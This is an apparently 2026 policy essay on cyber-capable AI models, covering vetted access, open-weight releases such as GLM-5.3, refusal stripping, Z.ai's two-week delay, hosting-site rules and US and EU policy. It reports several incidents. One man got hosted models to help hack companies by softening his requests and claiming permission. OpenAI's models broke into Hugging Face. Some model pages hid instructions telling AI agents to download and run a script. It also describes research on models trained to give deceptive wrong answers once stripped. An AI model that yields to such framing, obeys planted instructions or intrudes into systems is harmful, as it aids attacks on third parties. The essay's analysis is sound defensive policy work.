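Limiting access to approved users puts defenders without approval at a disadvantage. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Small firms and volunteer programmers are less likely to be included in such a group. Anthropic also blocks penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties (paid searches for flaws) on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit this work to people it trusts. It blocks techniques for hiding from security software too, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use them. A freelance tester without approval can't use Fable 5 for much of an ordinary job, but can use an open model.

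In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren argues that open models make the debate over access pointless, and he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got help by wording the request less aggressively and insisting he had permission.

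Uren concluded that nobody can tell a tester from a criminal without knowing more about who is asking. He also thought that a locally run open model could by then have given the man the same help. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer.

The case supports his point about refusals better than his point about access. Identity checks provide the information the models lacked, and this man would probably not have passed them. Open models, stripped or not, limit how long vetted access gives defenders an advantage, but they don't make it useless. Approved defenders had a lead of about four months with Mythos Preview and about five with Mythos 5 before open models caught up. Each new closed model can give them another lead.

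Lambert made a similar argument in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He called the delay between closed and open models "a total blessing", because it gives people time to study the newest abilities while leaving room for useful open models. He put the delay at 6 to 18 months, but for cyber tasks it has been four to seven months. He also guessed that a model like Mythos would need roughly 100 high-end processors, at about $10,000 a day, which would keep it out of most attackers' reach. But GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, and it is probably far cheaper to run because it has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Saxe estimated would need eight processors.

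Anthropic has a sensible rule for restricting defenders less as open models catch up. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many available models could find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it while it was still unknown would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic follows this rule, it should loosen Fable 5's restrictions somewhat each time a strong open model is released.

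### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still give defenders a head start by delaying their release. Z.ai held back the weights when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

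Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had trained the model to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than intended. Z.ai said it would spend about two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

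eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also planned to permanently limit the model's sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. The company's offer to scan open-source projects was part of a program called Open Source Shield, which also promised defenders access to the model. Z.ai wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," and argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools.

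On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and wrote that open models with cyber skills at or near the leading level would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Lambert and Saxe, who both want open models to be available, also expect more attacks, so Brockman's prediction is hard to dismiss on those grounds. They differ with him more over how to respond.

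Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the license lets people run the model themselves, train it further and use it commercially. The one exception is that a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a safety review before it sells access to the model, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

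This condition does little to stop misuse. It covers the largest cloud companies, which can already monitor their customers, and exempts small companies with weak identity checks. Abliteration.ai launched its stripped version three days after Z.ai published the weights. Any restrictions Z.ai placed on sensitive features also seem to have applied only to its own service. In later tests, the open model built working exploits and refused none of the CyberDualEval requests.

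Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, writes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. A rough calculation shows what they could have achieved at best. Suppose that partners find a flaw, its maker has a patch ready on the first day of the delay, and organizations install patches at a steady rate. If half of them install it within h days, the share protected after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

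In Kenna's data, h was about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software.

| Head start for defenders | Protected, Google and Microsoft products | Protected, Linux and SAP software |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as with GLM-5.3 | 36% | 1% |
| 30 days | 61% | 2% |
| Four months, as with Mythos Preview | 98% | 9% |

The real shares would be lower, because someone has to find the flaw and write the patch first. Two weeks could therefore protect a fair number of people whose software updates itself, but almost nobody who uses slowly patched systems. Even four months would leave most users of those systems exposed.

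A developer that delays a release for longer can't make anyone else wait. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training, and anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2's public weights. A delay of several months would probably work only if rival developers waited too.

The model's size restricts attackers for longer than the delay did. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion. Cornelißen found that even the most heavily compressed copy of the large model needs 217 gigabytes of memory and performs noticeably worse. He argues that an attacker who can afford such a machine could also have paid $20 for hosted access, so the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied. But he acknowledges that nobody can ban someone who runs the model at home.

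### Can training make refusals last?

Researchers have also tried to build models that stay safe after their weights are public. Some train a model to make its refusals harder to find and remove, or to make it resist further training. Others try to remove dangerous knowledge, either by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is training that suppresses knowledge the model already has.

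*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews these defenses. Most slow the attacks their designers anticipated but work less well against people who adapt. Attackers can often recover knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. Filtering training data has to happen before a model learns the material, so it can't protect existing models.

Filtering out knowledge of attacks would also seriously hurt defenders, because a model needs to understand how attacks work to repair the code they exploit. The filtered model might still be unsafe, since Zhuo and colleagues expect a capable model to work out attacks unaided. Filtering makes more sense in biology, where a developer can leave out much of the dangerous material without making the model a worse programmer.

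Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tried deception instead. He assumed that someone would succeed in stripping a model's refusals, so he trained models to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous requests once stripped. The released version still refuses such requests and otherwise behaves normally. Seven of the eight models he tested met his targets, and more than half of the answers from stripped copies of those seven contained a serious error. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has reason to distrust them all, so he did not aim to make every answer wrong. Persistent attackers still recovered some correct answers, and the method can't protect a model whose original version is already public.

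The tests used chemical and biological requests, where checking an answer takes time and materials. The method would probably work less well for hacking, because an attacker can run an exploit on a spare machine, often learn within seconds whether it works, and ask again if it doesn't. False answers could also mislead an incident responder who used a stripped copy to learn what a piece of malware does, since an explanation of malware can be harder to check than an exploit.

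Making refusals harder to remove protects only against requests that the model already refuses, and the leading open models of 2026 seldom refuse exploit work. If a developer trained a model to refuse it, penetration testers would lose that help too. At present, refusals that are harder to remove would help most against openly criminal requests, such as writing a threat to a ransomware victim. Defenders rarely need to make such requests, apart from people who test AI filters.

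### Rules for hosting sites

Most people who use a stripped model download it from someone else, so the sites that host the files have some influence. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a stripped model was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. It left up other stripped models by the same uploader, as well as models that other people advertised for offensive security, including one whose makers said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

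An uploader can satisfy a rule based on marketing by rewriting the description without changing the model. The rule may still keep some novices from finding a model marketed for crime. A rule against all stripped models would hinder attackers more, but it would also affect legitimate users.

Experts disagree about how much that matters. Philipp Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. He may be right, but no published count of users supports the claim, and even if only a small share of users are criminals, they could still do a lot of harm.

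Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that stripped models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but distinguishes that from giving everyone finished copies. The dispute over Metasploit is much the same. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

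Andy Arditi, whose research helped make refusal removal possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for an option between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. People could then adapt a model to their work without removing all of its safeguards. For computer security, such a model might analyze malware and write test exploits but still refuse to help extort a hospital. GLM-5.2 already comes fairly close to that, because it refuses little besides openly malicious requests. Most defenders would therefore lose little by using such a model, but a criminal could still strip out its remaining safeguards.

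Takedowns made Cobalt Strike harder to misuse, though the legal case for taking down stripped models is weaker. Stricter hosting rules would probably slow unskilled people who want help with openly criminal tasks. These rules would have little effect on exploit work, because the original models seldom refuse it.

Hosting sites can help defenders more clearly by removing files that attack the people who download them. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers at Malspark found five malicious model pages on Hugging Face in November 2026. Most were labeled "uncensored". Two contained a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but a copy of one was still available on another site,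 where it had 173 downloads.

### The June 2026 orders

The US government acted twice in June, both times mainly on hosted models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the Stimson Center, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. This screening could give defenders a short head start if the screeners share what they find. It would not apply to a Chinese developer that publishes weights without taking part.

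Ten days later, in response to the jailbreak that Amazon had found, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later lifted the restriction, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again.

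While it lasted, the order kept attackers from using the jailbreak on one of the strongest models. But it also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, and it didn't stop anyone from using open models. Foreign organizations learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. The Stimson Center warned that this could push other countries toward Chinese models.

Export controls are even harder to apply to open weights. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The Wassenaar controls on hacking tools had the same limit. A government could stop a company from publishing a model's weights, or restrict the processors needed to run the model.

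### Proposals on open weights

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had enacted neither by early December. A shutdown order would work on a hosted model but not on copies of an open one. The Senate draft could let the government stop the release of an American open model, but the strongest open models are Chinese.

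American policy on those Chinese models has focused more on competition than on refusals. In July a White House official accused Moonshot AI of large-scale, secret "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had imposed neither the sanctions nor a general ban and was relying on narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases.

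Congress has also looked for alternatives to a ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. On November 20, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and later cost billions to remove. The report recommends building an American alternative, tracking where Chinese models run, and sharing information about threats. Tracking would help defenders directly, because companies need to know which models they are using to secure them.

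On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should not be exempt from rules that make developers reduce foreseeable risks. A licensing law might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech and that any licensing system should protect free expression either way.

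The European Union's AI Act already applies to any model available in the EU, including an open model that a foreign developer posts on Hugging Face. Open-source models are exempt from most of the Act's duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and reduce the risks. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

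*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) found that the Act and its draft code of practice fit open models poorly because they rely on measures, such as protecting weights from theft and monitoring model use, that do nothing after the developer publishes the weights. De Gregorio suggests restricting particular abilities, such as automated exploit writing, instead of whole models. That would spare harmless uses, but he admits it is technically difficult. In CyberDualEval, the open models succeeded almost equally often at safe and risky tasks, which may explain the difficulty.

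China's decisions matter most because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. In July, Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export limits on them. He thought the government would not tolerate for long companies giving the public ever more powerful models with easily removed safeguards, and he suspected that the "golden age" of open releases was ending. Open releases continued at least until November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China imposed limits, attackers would keep the models they already have, but the gap between open and closed models would probably widen.

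### Openness and stronger systems

Supporters of openness would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target than restrict models. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this case after the Hugging Face breach in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026). He compared an AI model to a hammer, whose effect depends more on the person using it than on its design. By his account, closed models did the damage and an open one helped repair it. He accused some closed-model companies of stoking fear to get rules that would hurt their open competitors.

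The breach is weak evidence for Ng's broader claim that openness makes technology safer, because one case of a model helping defenders doesn't show how many attackers the same model has helped. Ng also accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, so he isn't arguing for refusal-stripped models.

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access works only briefly, concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and draws attention and money away from patching. In June it predicted that an open model would have Mythos's risky capabilities within a year. GLM-5.3 came close in two months, at least at building exploits. The center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

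The claim that restrictions draw resources away from repair is less convincing. Project Glasswing restricted a model so that defenders could use it for repairs first, and Anthropic also donated money and free use of its models. A head start does little good unless defenders use it to fix flaws, but it gives them a better chance of fixing everything in time.

Even companies that sell closed models have called for faster repairs. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter warning that defenders had little time left to prepare for AI attacks on hospitals and other organizations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). OpenAI had already started a program called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

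A patch that a clinic has installed still works against an attacker with a stripped model, and patching doesn't limit defenders' access to models. But it takes money and skilled labor, which are scarcest in the places that most need them. Public money could support maintainers who are overwhelmed by reports, help organizations without security staff, and pay to replace equipment that nobody can update. The Stimson Center found that the June 2 order had only vague provisions for such work. The administration had also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that sets federal patching deadlines.
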